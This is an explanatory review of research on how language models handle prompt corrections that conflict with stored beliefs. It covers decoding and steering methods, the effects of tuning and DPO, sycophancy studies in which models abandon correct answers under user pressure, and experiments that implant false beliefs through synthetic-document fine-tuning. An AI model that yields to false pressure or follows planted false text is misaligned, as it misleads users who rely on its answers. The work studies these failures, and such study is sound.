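Developers can also leave the heads alone and adjust the logits. Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues introduced, runs the model twice for each token, once with the correcting text in the prompt and once without it. It then computes

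z = (1 + a) · z_with − a · z_without

and applies softmax to the result. The number a sets the strength, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. In the example above, the correction worth 2 left the new answer behind by 1, and without the document it was behind by 3. With a = 1 the adjusted gap is

2 · (−1) − 1 · (−3) = +1,

so the probability of the new answer rises from 27% to 73%. Put another way, the method multiplies the correction's effect by 1 + a and leaves the old answer's original lead alone. At a = 0.5 the two answers would tie. If the document had not moved the scores at all, no value of a would help.

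In an early test, Shi and colleagues used NQ-Swap, a set of questions with documents in which a random name replaces the true answer, and counted a response as correct if it gave the replacement name. With a = 1, LLaMA-30B's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. On another early test, which asks for unusual endings to well-known proverbs, such as a version of "Better late than never" that ends in "early", its score rose from 25.8% to 50.6%. On both tests, the gain grew with model size in the only model family they tested at more than one size.

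Results for larger and newer models are mixed. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested chat models on facts they had already answered correctly, with a false replacement in the prompt. The score, out of 100, measures how often a model chose the prompt's answer and gives more weight to harder conflicts. Context-aware decoding raised Qwen2.5-72B from 42.6 to 67.7 but lowered Llama-3-70B from 38.1 to 37.0. The researchers suggest that a large model's outputs with and without the text may differ too little to give a useful signal, which corresponds to a correction close to zero in the example.

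Researchers trained one small model to follow the prompt and another to follow its memory, then added a multiple of the difference between the two models' scores to a large model's scores. This brought Llama-3-70B to 66.7 and Qwen2.5-72B to 89.3. It also made Qwen follow the prompt more often on a set of real conflicts that included facts that had changed over time. Negative multiples favoured memory instead. At strong settings, Qwen's average on a sample of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.5% to 83.1%.

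### Steering the activations

A third approach changes the residual stream while the model is reading or answering. In activation steering, researchers average a model's activations over two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other to get a vector v. They then add a multiple of v to the activations h on new prompts, so that h becomes h + αv. Nobody knows exactly why this works. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds on the idea that models represent the log odds of a concept along a single direction. If that is right, steering acts much like a correction in the prompt and adds a roughly fixed amount to the log odds of one answer over another.

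Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, built a vector for the choice between copying an answer from the prompt and recalling a stored fact. They collected pairs of sentences, one relevant and one irrelevant to a fact the model learned in pretraining. In one pair, the relevant sentence places Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, in the Americas, while the irrelevant one mentions the Americas only as a source of heirloom seeds. The vector is the average activation at the word "Americas" (or the matching word in other pairs) in irrelevant sentences minus the average in relevant ones. Adding it to the model's activations should make the model disregard the prompt's answer, and subtracting it should make the model copy that answer.

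Farahani and colleagues induced copying with a multiple of −3 but needed +30 to restore recall, which returned only when they intervened at the word for the false answer. Multiples of 100 in either direction made the text incoherent. They conclude that copying is easier to induce, although success rates do not follow the same order. On one question set, steering made Gemma2-2B copy in at most 34% of cases and recall in up to 66%. The two tests also used different prompts. The prompts for copying were vague sentences that mentioned a name without offering it as the answer, such as a note that official logs included an entry for it. Because these prompts contained no correction, a model steered to repeat the name was not accepting one.

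#### Outdated code

Bae and colleagues applied steering to a problem closer to everyday outdated beliefs. Programming libraries change, and a model trained before a change will keep calling functions that no longer exist. The researchers had Llama 3 models solve Python exercises and noted which functions the models used. They then repeated each exercise with a statement that one of those functions had been removed. The removals were invented, but they contradicted knowledge the models had learned in pretraining.

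Llama 3 8B still used the supposedly removed function in 83% of cases. When the prompt also named a replacement that worked identically, 26% of programs used only the new function, 52% used only the old one, and 14% used both. Among the programs that complied, about 55% passed the tests when the prompt named a replacement, compared with 81% when it only said that a function had been removed. Continuing to use the old function may sometimes be reasonable. Python is unlikely to drop one of its basic operators, and claims that it had done so influenced the 8B model's code the least.

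Model size had different effects on different tasks. When the prompt simply stated a false capital, the 8B model gave its stored answer 99% of the time and the 1B model 35%. In coding tasks, the larger models followed the prompt more often than the smallest one, perhaps because a model can avoid a familiar function only if it knows how to write the program another way.

The researchers also asked if the model's activations showed whether it was relying on its weights or the prompt. They trained a separate probe for each layer, a simple classifier that reads the residual stream at the first token of the answer. The best probes were almost perfect when trained and tested on the same type of task. But the code data contained equal numbers of prompts with and without a conflict, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising the form of the prompt. In a harder test, the researchers trained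 probes on factual questions and tested them on code. At most layers, accuracy stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. It peaked at 80.65% at layer 20 of the 8B model and was back to 50% two layers later. This is some evidence that the two tasks share a signal, but a developer would need to know which layer to read.

Steering had modest effects. Bae and colleagues counted a success when a response that had not followed the chosen source did so after steering. With the vector from factual questions, the 8B model switched in 12.6% of the code cases overall, with rates of 25.0% for switches to its stored knowledge and 9.2% for switches to the prompt. Correcting outdated code requires a switch to the prompt, and vectors made from code did little better at producing one, with rates of 10.5% on one set of exercises and 5.7% on the other.

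### When the prompt is wrong

The calculation doesn't depend on whether the document is true. Suppose the old answer is correct and leads by 3, and the prompt includes a false document that cuts that lead by 2. With a = 1, context-aware decoding gives the false answer a 73% chance, the same as it gave the true answer in the earlier example. The method therefore amplifies a web page written to mislead the model as much as a genuine update.

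In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four models on facts from pretraining that each model reliably knew or reliably got wrong, supplying a true or a false passage. When the model was right and the passage false, context-aware decoding produced the correct answer in less than 1% of cases, and ordinary decoding did so in 1% to 5%. The models already followed almost any false passage under ordinary decoding, so context-aware decoding could do little to increase this tendency.

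Context-aware decoding also reduced accuracy when the passage was right. When a true passage contradicted a wrong belief, Llama3-8B answered correctly 59.5% of the time with ordinary decoding and 21.75% with context-aware decoding. All four models got worse. The test accepted only exact matches, and many of the failures were errors in the form of the answer rather than returns to the old belief. The formula changes the score of every token, including the one that ends the response, so Llama3-8B kept going after the answer and copied whole sentences from the passage, while Qwen2.5-7B stopped early and shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Shi's models had followed the prompt much less often under ordinary decoding, so they had more room to improve.

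Part of the trouble is that the strength of the correction is fixed. *CoCoA* (2025) reports that a fixed strength overcorrects when the prompt and the model's memory agree and undercorrects when they conflict subtly. *AdaCAD* (2024) instead sets the strength at each token according to how far the model's outputs with and without the prompt text diverge. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, this avoided much of the damage, but the method still gave the correct answer in at most about 3% of cases with a false passage, because a large divergence shows only that the two sources disagree.

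Jiang and colleagues therefore let the adjustment either strengthen or weaken the passage's effect. At each token, their method compares the model's highest token probability with and without the passage. If the passage raises that probability, the method amplifies the passage's effect. Otherwise, it moves the scores back towards the model's memory. Correct answers rose to between 16% and 33% with false passages, and the method did about as well as ordinary decoding or better with true ones.

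However, a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its belief is outdated. In the example, the model gives "Two" a 95% chance without the document and 73% with the correction worth 2. Because the document made the model less confident, this method would move the scores back towards memory and lower the new answer from 27% to about 24%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't account for how reliable a source is or whether the evidence is consistent. A firmly held outdated belief contradicted by a true correction can produce the same two sets of logits as a firmly held true belief contradicted by a false one, so a rule that uses only those logits can't tell the two cases apart.

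## How instruction tuning and RLHF shift the balance

How strongly a model favors a stored answer over a correction depends partly on the training that follows pretraining. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that instruction tuning helps models use corrections at first, but that further tuning reverses much of the gain. One would expect the initial gain, because many instruction-tuning examples require the model to work from a text that the user supplies.

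### A rise and then a fall

Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three common instruction datasets and tested each model repeatedly during training. Their test prompts contradicted what the models had learned in pretraining. Some contained altered biographies of 500 real people, some described invented world events, and others asked for a famous saying with the wrong ending. The context-following rate is the share of answers to such prompts that contain the prompt's version.

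While Llama2-7B trained on the TULU dataset, this rate rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. On the invented events alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before falling. Goyal and colleagues call this pattern context-parametric inversion. It appeared with all three models and all three datasets, and telling the model to prefer the supplied text did not prevent it.

Meanwhile, the average score on four standard benchmarks kept improving. One of them, SQuAD, tests whether a model can answer from a passage. But its passages agree with the facts, so a model that answers from memory instead may lose few points there.

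The researchers tested several simple explanations for the drop, mostly with Llama2-7B and the Alpaca dataset, and found evidence against each. Overfitting does not explain it, because the rate often peaked well before the model had seen all the training data once. To test whether new facts learned during tuning were competing with the prompts, the researchers removed the 5% of examples that mentioned countries or their capitals, but the rate still dropped on a test about capitals. The drop also remained when they kept only the examples with supplied text, about 30% of the total, and it appeared after training on SQuAD, so a shortage of such examples does not explain it either.

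### Context that repeats what the model knows

The effect depended on whether the model needed the supplied text to respond. It needs a table of scores to rank footballers by score, but it can name the country Lionel Messi plays for without reading an overview of his career. Goyal and colleagues measured how well the model predicted each response without the text, then removed the 25% of examples it predicted best. When they trained the model on the rest, its context-following rate barely dropped.

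They also proved a version of this for a transformer with one layer and one attention head, under simplifying assumptions. Its input consists of a context token c (Bangkok), a subject s (Thailand) and a relation r (capital). The scores for the next token are

z = a_c · v_c + a_s · v_s + a_r · v_r,

where a_c, a_s and a_r are the attention weights on the three tokens, and each v holds the scores that its token contributes. At first, the examples that need the context have the highest loss, so they dominate the updates and raise a_c. As their loss shrinks, the other examples account for more of each update. In those examples v_s already favours the right answer, and the model can reduce its remaining error by raising a_s.

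If a prompt gives Chiang Mai as the capital of Thailand, the early rise in a_c makes "Chiang Mai" more likely, and the later rise in a_s makes "Bangkok" more likely again. The proof covers only two training steps. In Llama2-7B, average attention to the supplied text also rose and then fell, though the researchers do not claim that this caused the change in its answers. The filtering experiment is stronger evidence, because the drop nearly disappeared when they filtered the training data.

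Their explanation suggests several remedies, but each one they tried had limits:

| Change to training | Effect on following the prompt | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 25% of Alpaca examples that need the text least | Almost no drop on invented events | Lower benchmark scores |
| Add examples with false names swapped in, equal to 10% of Alpaca | Better on biographies, no better on sayings | SQuAD accuracy fell from 76% to 62% |
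| Add such examples to TULU, making up 1% | Very little improvement on biographies | The decline continued |
| Train only the weights that determine attention | Better on invented events, no better on biographies or sayings | Benchmark scores can suffer |

The swapped names helped mainly on tests that resembled them, so a developer using that remedy would have to anticipate the kinds of corrections users will make.

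Later work also suggests that the outcome depends on the training examples. *When Long Helps Short* (2025) reports that supervised tuning on long texts makes models favour the prompt, while tuning on short texts makes them favour parametric knowledge. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, saw no comparable fall in context-following when they tuned Llama-3.2-1B on other data. The rate stayed around 80 to 90% on two sets of conflicts, one of them from Goyal's group. However, supervised tuning made this model and three others more likely to use short, fluent passages that shared words with the question, and these qualities are a poor guide to whether a correction is true.

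### One sentence or a whole passage

Comparing a model before and after tuning shows where it ends up, but not any rise and fall in between. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Rewired or Gated?* for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B. They contradicted 764 pretrained facts (870 for Gemma) in two ways. The terse form was a single false sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." The coherent form was a short passage in which an NBA team drafts Messi and his play on the court wins praise. The rates below are the shares of prompts after which the model's next few words gave the false answer.

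| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, instruct | Passage, base | Passage, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning lowered the rate by 41 to 50 percentage points for the single sentence and by at most 12 for the passage. Pandere and colleagues interpret this as scepticism towards unsupported contradictions. But their prompts allow a simpler explanation. They used no chat formatting, and each single-sentence prompt gave the false sentence and then repeated it without its last word. A base model, trained only to continue text, may supply that word simply by repeating the sentence. The passages also contained the false answer three to five times and ended with a question, so they differed from the single sentences in more than the evidence they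 gave.

The gap in ordinary chat could therefore be smaller, but its direction is consistent with Goyal and colleagues' finding that late tuning makes models rely more on memory. If the result extends beyond pretrained facts, a one-line note such as "The return period is now 14 days" is more likely to fail than a paragraph explaining the change.

Tuning could have produced this shift by creating new circuits or by adjusting existing ones. Pandere and colleagues ranked attention heads by how strongly each one moved the model between the two answers, then compared the top heads in the base and instruct versions. They measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Before looking at the results, they decided that an overlap above 0.6 would count as the same circuit and one below 0.3 as a rewired circuit. The overlap between heads was 0.60 to 0.82.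 The overlap for connections between components was lower, at 0.39 to 0.61, but still above the range for rewiring.

They then disabled the five heads that most favoured the prompt. In the base models, this lowered the context-following rate by 31 to 83 points, while disabling random heads from the same half of the network hardly changed it. Disabling the same five heads in the instruct models also lowered their rates, which were already low. So tuning seems to have regulated an existing circuit, at least in models of this size. The comparison cannot show whether supervised tuning or later training was responsible.

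### Separating supervised tuning from RLHF

Supervised tuning shows a model one good response to each request, whereas preference training shows it two and favours one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common form of preference training that needs neither a separate model of people's ratings nor reinforcement learning. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, it lowers the loss

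log(1 + exp(−β · d)), where

d = log[p_w(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log[p_w(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x)].

Here p_ref gives the probabilities from before this stage, and β is a fixed number that scales the comparison. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Some developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts tasks and a program checks the results.

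A few developers publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after each training stage, but no comparison of these checkpoints isolates the effect of RLHF on outdated beliefs. The published stages mostly use DPO or a related method instead of reinforcement learning on human ratings, and AI models wrote and judged many of the responses. Each stage also introduces new data as well as a new method.

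Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, came closer to a controlled test by training one instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, in nine different ways. They wrote prompts contradicting 1,089 facts that the original model knew and counted how often each version gave the prompt's answer, excluding responses that gave neither that answer nor the original one. The original model scored 55.8%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers to ordinary questions raised this only to 56.9%, although the model became much better at those questions. Supervised tuning that included conflicts gave 62.0%, compared with 58.3% for similar tuning without them. DPO gave 64.6%. On conflicts like those in the DPO training data, DPO raised the scores of five models from between 36% and 59% to between 94% and 98%.

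This does not show that preference training in general makes models accept corrections. DPO used 4,500 pairs from a dataset of conflicts and went through them three times, whereas supervised tuning went through 1,500 examples twice. Pairs chosen for other purposes can have different effects. Wangsajaya and colleagues found that DPO largely undid Llama-3.2-1B's new preference for easy texts, but that DPO on a different set of pairs strengthened Llama-3.1-8B's preference for texts resembling the question.

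Reinforcement learning has a further limitation, which is that it can reward only what the model actually tries. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with very small models trained from scratch on puzzle games. A key normally opens a chest 80% of the time, but some chests have changed and need a hammer. If a share ν of them has changed, then after k failures with the key, the probability that the player is facing a changed chest is

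π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) · 0.2^k).

With ν = 0.05, this gives 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching to the hammer is the better choice above roughly 44%.

Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer about as often as these probabilities suggest. Afterwards they were more decisive, and their probability of choosing the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failure and rose from 56% to 77% after two. But none of 90 runs learned to switch when the original games had shown the switch in at most one in 232 such decisions. In those runs, reinforcement learning kept rewarding the key and cut the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half. With four to eight times as much training on the one-in-232 case, 15 of 20 runs did learn to switch.

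These games are only an analogy, because a failed key is different from a correction in a prompt. Rarity also does not fully explain Gupta and Gupta's result. They used supervised tuning to make the prompt's answer more common among the model's attempts, but reinforcement learning still added almost nothing. Other researchers they cite did improve models' use of evidence by rewarding it directly.

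### Beliefs about the model itself

Tuning also teaches a model what to say about itself. For example, a developer might train a model with no internet access to answer requests for today's news with "I can't browse the web." If a company later connects the model to a search tool and describes the tool in the system prompt, that answer is outdated, but the model may still give it.

Goyal and colleagues' explanation could account for this, though that is conjecture. If the right answer during training was always "I can't browse", the model could learn it without using the part of the prompt that lists tools. Users' reports of assistants denying that they have a tool are anecdotal, and nobody can tell whether the tool was available and working without the full prompt and the software's logs. No controlled study appears to have measured how often such denials occur or which stage of training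 causes them. Researchers could test this by giving each checkpoint of one model the same working tool and counting the denials.

Some self-descriptions clearly give way to the prompt, as when Gemini claimed to be Qwen in Smith and colleagues' test.

### Giving way to false corrections

Tuned models can also have the opposite fault and abandon correct beliefs under pressure. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced Med-Stress, a test that puts models under increasing pressure after they have made a diagnosis. Among the nine leading models tested, being good at diagnosis did not guarantee sticking to a correct diagnosis, and several models had large gaps between the two abilities.

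Such yielding to a user is a form of sycophancy, and the usual explanation for it is preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) traces this view to evidence that people, and models trained on their ratings, often prefer well-written responses that agree with the user. Training on such preferences could reward agreement even when the user is wrong. The direct evidence on RLHF is disputed. Tran cites early experiments by Perez and colleagues as evidence that RLHF contributes to sycophancy, but *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same work that large pretrained models already agreed with users and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

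Yang and colleagues tested three open model families at each training stage. In one test, a user disputes correct answers to maths and medical questions with increasingly elaborate rebuttals. After supervised tuning, the models conceded in 51 to 61% of cases. Preference training lowered this rate in two families and raised it by 3.3 points in the third, OLMo 3. Two other tests measured agreement with opinions and excessive validation in personal advice. Across the nine comparisons, preference training increased sycophancy in four, by 4.2 points on average.

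*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in the same OLMo 3 model. The researchers challenged correct answers to multiple-choice questions with short messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". DPO raised the share of answers that the model abandoned from 12% to 32%. The results may differ because Blank's group used only questions that every model in the study answered correctly. In Yang's test, the supervised model already gave way about 60% of the time, which left less room for an increase.

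Blank and colleagues traced the effect to the models that wrote the training pairs. For about half of OLMo 3's pairs, a large Qwen3 model wrote the preferred response and a very small one wrote the rejected response. The large model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in at a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels lowered the rate to 0.6%. The data contained no obvious examples of a model wrongly giving in, but DPO can amplify any difference between the preferred and rejected responses, even one too slight to notice in a single response. Tülu 3, whose pairs came from a wider mix of models, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO.

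A much larger survey, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), also found no single training stage responsible for models yielding to users. It examined 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, mainly on moral judgements. In most lineages, models already yielded before post-training, which then raised or lowered how much they yielded on average. Supervised tuning and DPO largely determined which questions a model yielded on, so two models with the same average can yield on different questions.

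Yao and colleagues explain how post-training can make a model both more stubborn and more compliant. They gave 13 checkpoints from five lineages multiple-choice questions, mostly about facts and reasoning, and measured how far each model's answer led another option. They then measured how much a suggestion reduced that lead. As in the World Cup example, the answer changes only when the suggestion's effect is larger than the lead.

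Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times larger but did not weaken the effect of suggestions. Because of the larger lead, the tuned models changed their answers less often than the base models did when "I think the answer is B" came before the question. A larger lead helps a model resist bad advice, but it also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

The same sentence had a much stronger effect as a reply to the model's answer. Tuned models then switched to the user's wrong option on 61 to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12 to 52% when the sentence came first. Most gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as uncertain ones. When the user objected without naming an alternative, every tuned checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base model. This was already true after supervised tuning, so a model's own preference training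 cannot be the only cause. But Yang and colleagues point out that other preference-trained models wrote much of the supervised data.

If a user objects to an outdated answer and the model switches to the right one, it might have switched to a wrong one just as easily. Its agreement is therefore weak evidence that it has adopted the new fact.

### When resistance is useful

Resisting a correction is a fault only if the correction is true. Web pages contain mistakes, and attackers can plant false statements where a model will read them. Suppose that a share q of the messages contradicting a model's beliefs is true, and that the model follows a share r of all such messages, whether true or false. Suppose also that the model is right whenever the message is wrong, and that it always gives one of the two answers. It then ends up right in a share

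q · r + (1 − q) · (1 − r)

of cases. For Llama-3.2-3B and single-sentence contradictions, r was 0.675 before tuning and 0.263 afterwards. If nine in ten messages are false, tuning raises the share of right answers from 36% to 69%. If nine in ten are true, it lowers the share from 64% to 31%. Pandere and colleagues measured r only on false statements, so the second calculation assumes that terse true ones fare no better. On these assumptions, resistance helps when most contradictions are false, and does harm when a company uses the prompt mainly to supply checked updates.

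This resistance is also a narrow defence. The instruct models still accepted about 88% or more of the coherent false passages, so an attacker can often get past it by writing a paragraph instead of a sentence. Making a model rely more on its prompt, however, can make it easier to mislead. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models fine-tuned with more supporting text became more accurate when the text was right, but generally less robust when the text conflicted with the correct answer. Xiao and colleagues' remedy for sycophancy, fine-tuning meant to teach evidence-based resistance, nearly eliminated changes of belief under pressure, which is an improvement only if the model still revises its diagnosis when a new test result calls for it.

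A better model would follow true corrections more often than false ones, which requires using clues such as the source and the reasons given. Yao and colleagues suggest that it should keep a firm answer when faced with an objection that gives no reasons, give a credible source more weight than a discredited one, and yield less the more certain it is. Each of these behaviors appeared in some of their checkpoints, but no checkpoint showed all three. Even when the prompt described a source as almost always wrong, tuned models discounted its claim only slightly.

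The tuned Qwen2.5 model's certainty affected whether it kept an answer more than the other models' certainty did. When a user named a wrong alternative, it gave up nearly all of its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its most certain ones. Like decoding rules that rely on confidence, this tendency would make the model more likely to keep an outdated answer it was confident in.

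## How implanted beliefs stand up to correction

A model trained on a false claim can keep believing it despite warnings, arguments and long reasoning, but a detailed account of the truth usually changes its next answer. Most of the evidence comes from Slocum and colleagues, who used synthetic documents to implant 24 false claims in copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one claim per copy, and then tried to talk each copy out of its claim. Nine claims were egregious, including the 450°F cake. Five were subtle, five concerned events before the model's knowledge cutoff, and five concerned events after it.

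For comparison, the researchers put the same claims in the system prompt of the original model and left its weights alone. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 prompts that were meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best. On ordinary tasks, the prompted models behaved much like the fine-tuned ones and used the false claims in code and estimates. They differed under pressure:

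| Test | Implanted, plausible claim | Implanted, egregious claim | Claim only in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that training contained something false | Slightly weaker | Weaker for some claims | Much weaker |
| Request to find what is false in a text | Little change | Much weaker | Much weaker |
| Four-turn debate | Little change | Weaker for some claims | Often abandoned |

Slocum and colleagues plot these results by class but don't print percentages, so the table gives only rough sizes. The results are based on the belief rate, which is again the share of unambiguous responses that fit the false claim.

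The results for events after the cutoff need particular caution. The original model already often favoured the false version, so a fine-tuned model that keeps such a claim may mostly be repeating the original model's guess. The original model also declined to answer about half of the open questions on these events, and the scores exclude those refusals.

### A warning without a replacement

Because the warning supplied no replacement fact, the model had to doubt the right belief and then recall what it had learned before.

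One implanted claim was that in August 2022 Kansas voters had passed a constitutional amendment removing abortion protections, by 52% to 48%. In fact, they rejected it. Even with the warning in its system prompt, the fine-tuned model answered that the amendment had passed, "according to verified information". The prompted model, given the same warning, answered that voters had defeated the amendment. The original weights therefore contained the true result, but the warning did not lead the model to give it after fine-tuning.

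The researchers tried increasingly explicit warnings. They first asked the model to scrutinise its knowledge, then added that some of its recent answers had supported a false belief, and finally that its training had aimed to make it believe something false. Each addition lowered belief slightly in the fine-tuned models and substantially in the prompted ones. Moving the warning from the system prompt to the user's message made it slightly more effective. Adding a blog post about synthetic document finetuning to the system prompt had no effect.

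A warning is even less likely to correct a naturally outdated belief, because the model's weights may not contain the newer fact. In that case, the model can at most say that its information may be out of date. That would help the user, but these tests would not count it as an improvement because the judge discards unclear answers.

### Asking the model to find the mistake

In the critique test, the model read a text that asserted its implanted claim and had to say what was false in it. In one version, the model answered a question, criticised its own answer, and then answered again. It was sometimes better at finding the error when the researchers told it that another model had written the text.

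These requests substantially weakened belief in egregious claims but had much less effect on plausible ones. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned Kansas model exactly what was false in a text about the amendment, it looked for an error but picked the wrong claim. It questioned whether courts were still blocking a six-week abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

The gravity model, by contrast, did identify its false law as an error when asked to criticise a text. One possible reason is that the inverse square law appears very often in pretraining text. Fine-tuning may make the false law the model's usual answer to a physics question without removing everything that contradicts it, and a request to find errors may lead the model to use that older knowledge. The Kansas result would have appeared in far fewer documents, so the model would have less earlier knowledge of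 it to use.

Another experiment fits this explanation. When researchers also asserted the implanted claim in the system prompt, belief in subtle claims and recent events rose slightly, but belief in egregious claims fell significantly. Stating an absurd claim in the prompt, even as true, may make the model more likely to detect the conflict with what it learned earlier.

### Four turns of argument

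For the debate, the researchers instructed Claude 4 Sonnet to point out contradictions that followed from the false claim and to persuade the fine-tuned model to give it up. The fine-tuned models often responded with counterarguments that used details from their training documents.

In the Kansas debate, the opponent objected that a four-point margin was too narrow to have such immediate legal consequences. The fine-tuned model replied that high rural turnout and a campaign for "reasonable restrictions" had won the vote. By the last turn it was praising the opponent's "meticulous analysis", but it never changed its claim about the result. The prompted model eventually called its own account "problematic" but did not give the real outcome either.

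The opponent's argument was a weak correction because the opponent attacked the story's plausibility and never told the fine-tuned model that Kansans had voted the amendment down. Narrow votes can have large consequences, so a model with a true belief about a close referendum could reasonably have defended it in the same way. The debate shows that an implanted belief can survive criticism, but it is weaker evidence about whether the belief would survive a clear statement of the right answer.

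Slocum and colleagues also gave the models outside facts that contradicted their claims. The models often replied that the matter required "a nuanced understanding" and kept both the facts and the claims. The belief was just as strong when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean, and adding as many as ten distracting clauses did not weaken it, so it was not just a response to familiar questions.

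### Supplying the true account

Implanted beliefs were much easier to correct when the prompt contained a full account of the truth. The researchers set up a fictional agent, a model that can use tools, and wrote the beginning of its response. In this opening, the agent called a web search tool that returned several paragraphs describing the truth, and the belief rate fell substantially.

The researchers also ran the reverse test, giving the original model a search result that described the false version. For most types of claim, the original model adopted the falsehood about as readily as the fine-tuned models adopted the truth. A long, authoritative text evidently moves the answer in either direction, so the fine-tuned models' acceptance of the correction does not show that they recognised it as true.

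The account of the truth also changed answers considerably when it came from the system prompt or a user. Web documents had the strongest effect and the system prompt had the weakest, while users had more effect when they presented the evidence with more confidence and authority. All three sources changed answers more than warnings or arguments did. This agrees with Tran's finding on pretrained trivia errors that corrections work mainly by supplying the right answer. However, these prompts contained far more text than most users would write, and the researchers scored only the model's next answer.

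Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, had earlier put the true fact in the system prompt, but their fine-tuned models generally still seemed to hold the false belief. Models given the false claim only in a prompt did badly on one measure, which asked them to reason about the two versions and choose one. Slocum and colleagues found the system prompt more effective, perhaps because theirs contained a whole account instead of a single fact. The two studies also used different claims, so prompt length may not be the only reason.

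In a harder test, which Slocum and colleagues call context comparison, the prompt contained both the true and the false account, and the model had to decide which was more likely. Fine-tuned models showed no strong belief in egregious claims. Implanted beliefs that contradict basic knowledge of the world are thus the least robust, whether the model has to criticise them or compare them with the truth.

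Outdated beliefs are usually plausible. Nothing in basic science or history contradicts the belief that a former prime minister is still in office or that an old return policy still applies. In this respect, outdated beliefs resemble the implanted claims that survived best.

### How the cake belief survives longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which gives it more chances to notice a mistake. Slocum and colleagues tested whether this helps by implanting six claims, including the cake claim, in Qwen3-32B. Two claims came from each of the egregious, subtle and before-cutoff classes.

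The researchers varied the amount of reasoning in four ways. They asked the model to think for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps, to analyse the question in increasing depth, or to think as if it had anything from five seconds to a full working day. They also forced exact token budgets by cutting off reasoning that ran too long and blocking the end-of-reasoning token when it came too early. Every version told the model to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and internally consistent.

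None of the methods consistently reduced belief in the false claims, even the egregious ones. The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model began to repeat itself at that point. More reasoning also had little effect in the context comparison test, where the true account was already in the prompt.

The cake transcript shows how a belief can last through this process. The model brings up the correct temperature, 350°F, without being told it. It acknowledges that this is common advice but concludes that 450°F is best. Slocum and colleagues report that it still gives this answer after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

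Training text for implanted claims often includes reasons to believe them. In a sample conversation researchers generated for a related experiment, an assistant says that 450°F produces a dark crust and a quick, even rise. A model trained on such arguments can treat 350°F as a popular habit that experts know to be wrong. If a user only repeats the usual temperature, the model may therefore already be able to explain it away.

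Models rarely switched between the true and false versions of a claim while reasoning. In each group of claims, at most about 10% of reasoning traces began with one version and ended with the other. Most of these switches were from the implanted false version to the true one on egregious claims, but from true to false on more plausible claims.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that reasoning training gives models little incentive to question firmly held factual beliefs. If so, these tests are better evidence of how Qwen3 uses its reasoning than of how much reasoning could achieve. A model trained to check its assumptions might do better with the same number of tokens.

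### What truth probes detect

A model might say 450°F while its activations still represent the statement as false. To look for such a difference, the researchers used truth probes, which estimate from the activations whether a statement is true. For the activations h at the last token of a statement, a probe computes

P(true | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u · h + b))),

where u is a direction and b a constant, both fitted to examples. They trained the probe on 200 true and false statements about ordinary facts, such as whether a named airline is a company. They then applied it to pairs of answers about each implanted claim and counted how often it rated the false answer true and the true answer false.

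By this measure, both fine-tuning and prompting succeeded with most claims outside the egregious class. But the prompted models gave up their claims easily under pressure, so a positive result on this probe is not enough to show that a belief is firm. When the researchers added the warning about false training, the belief rate measured by the probe fell more in the prompted models than in the fine-tuned ones.

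For a stricter test, the researchers trained probes on implanted claims as well. They put 20 false and 20 true claims into a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested 20 topics they had not trained the model on. Each probe learned from 59 of the 60 topics and then classified statements about the remaining one. It could succeed only by finding a direction that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements in general.

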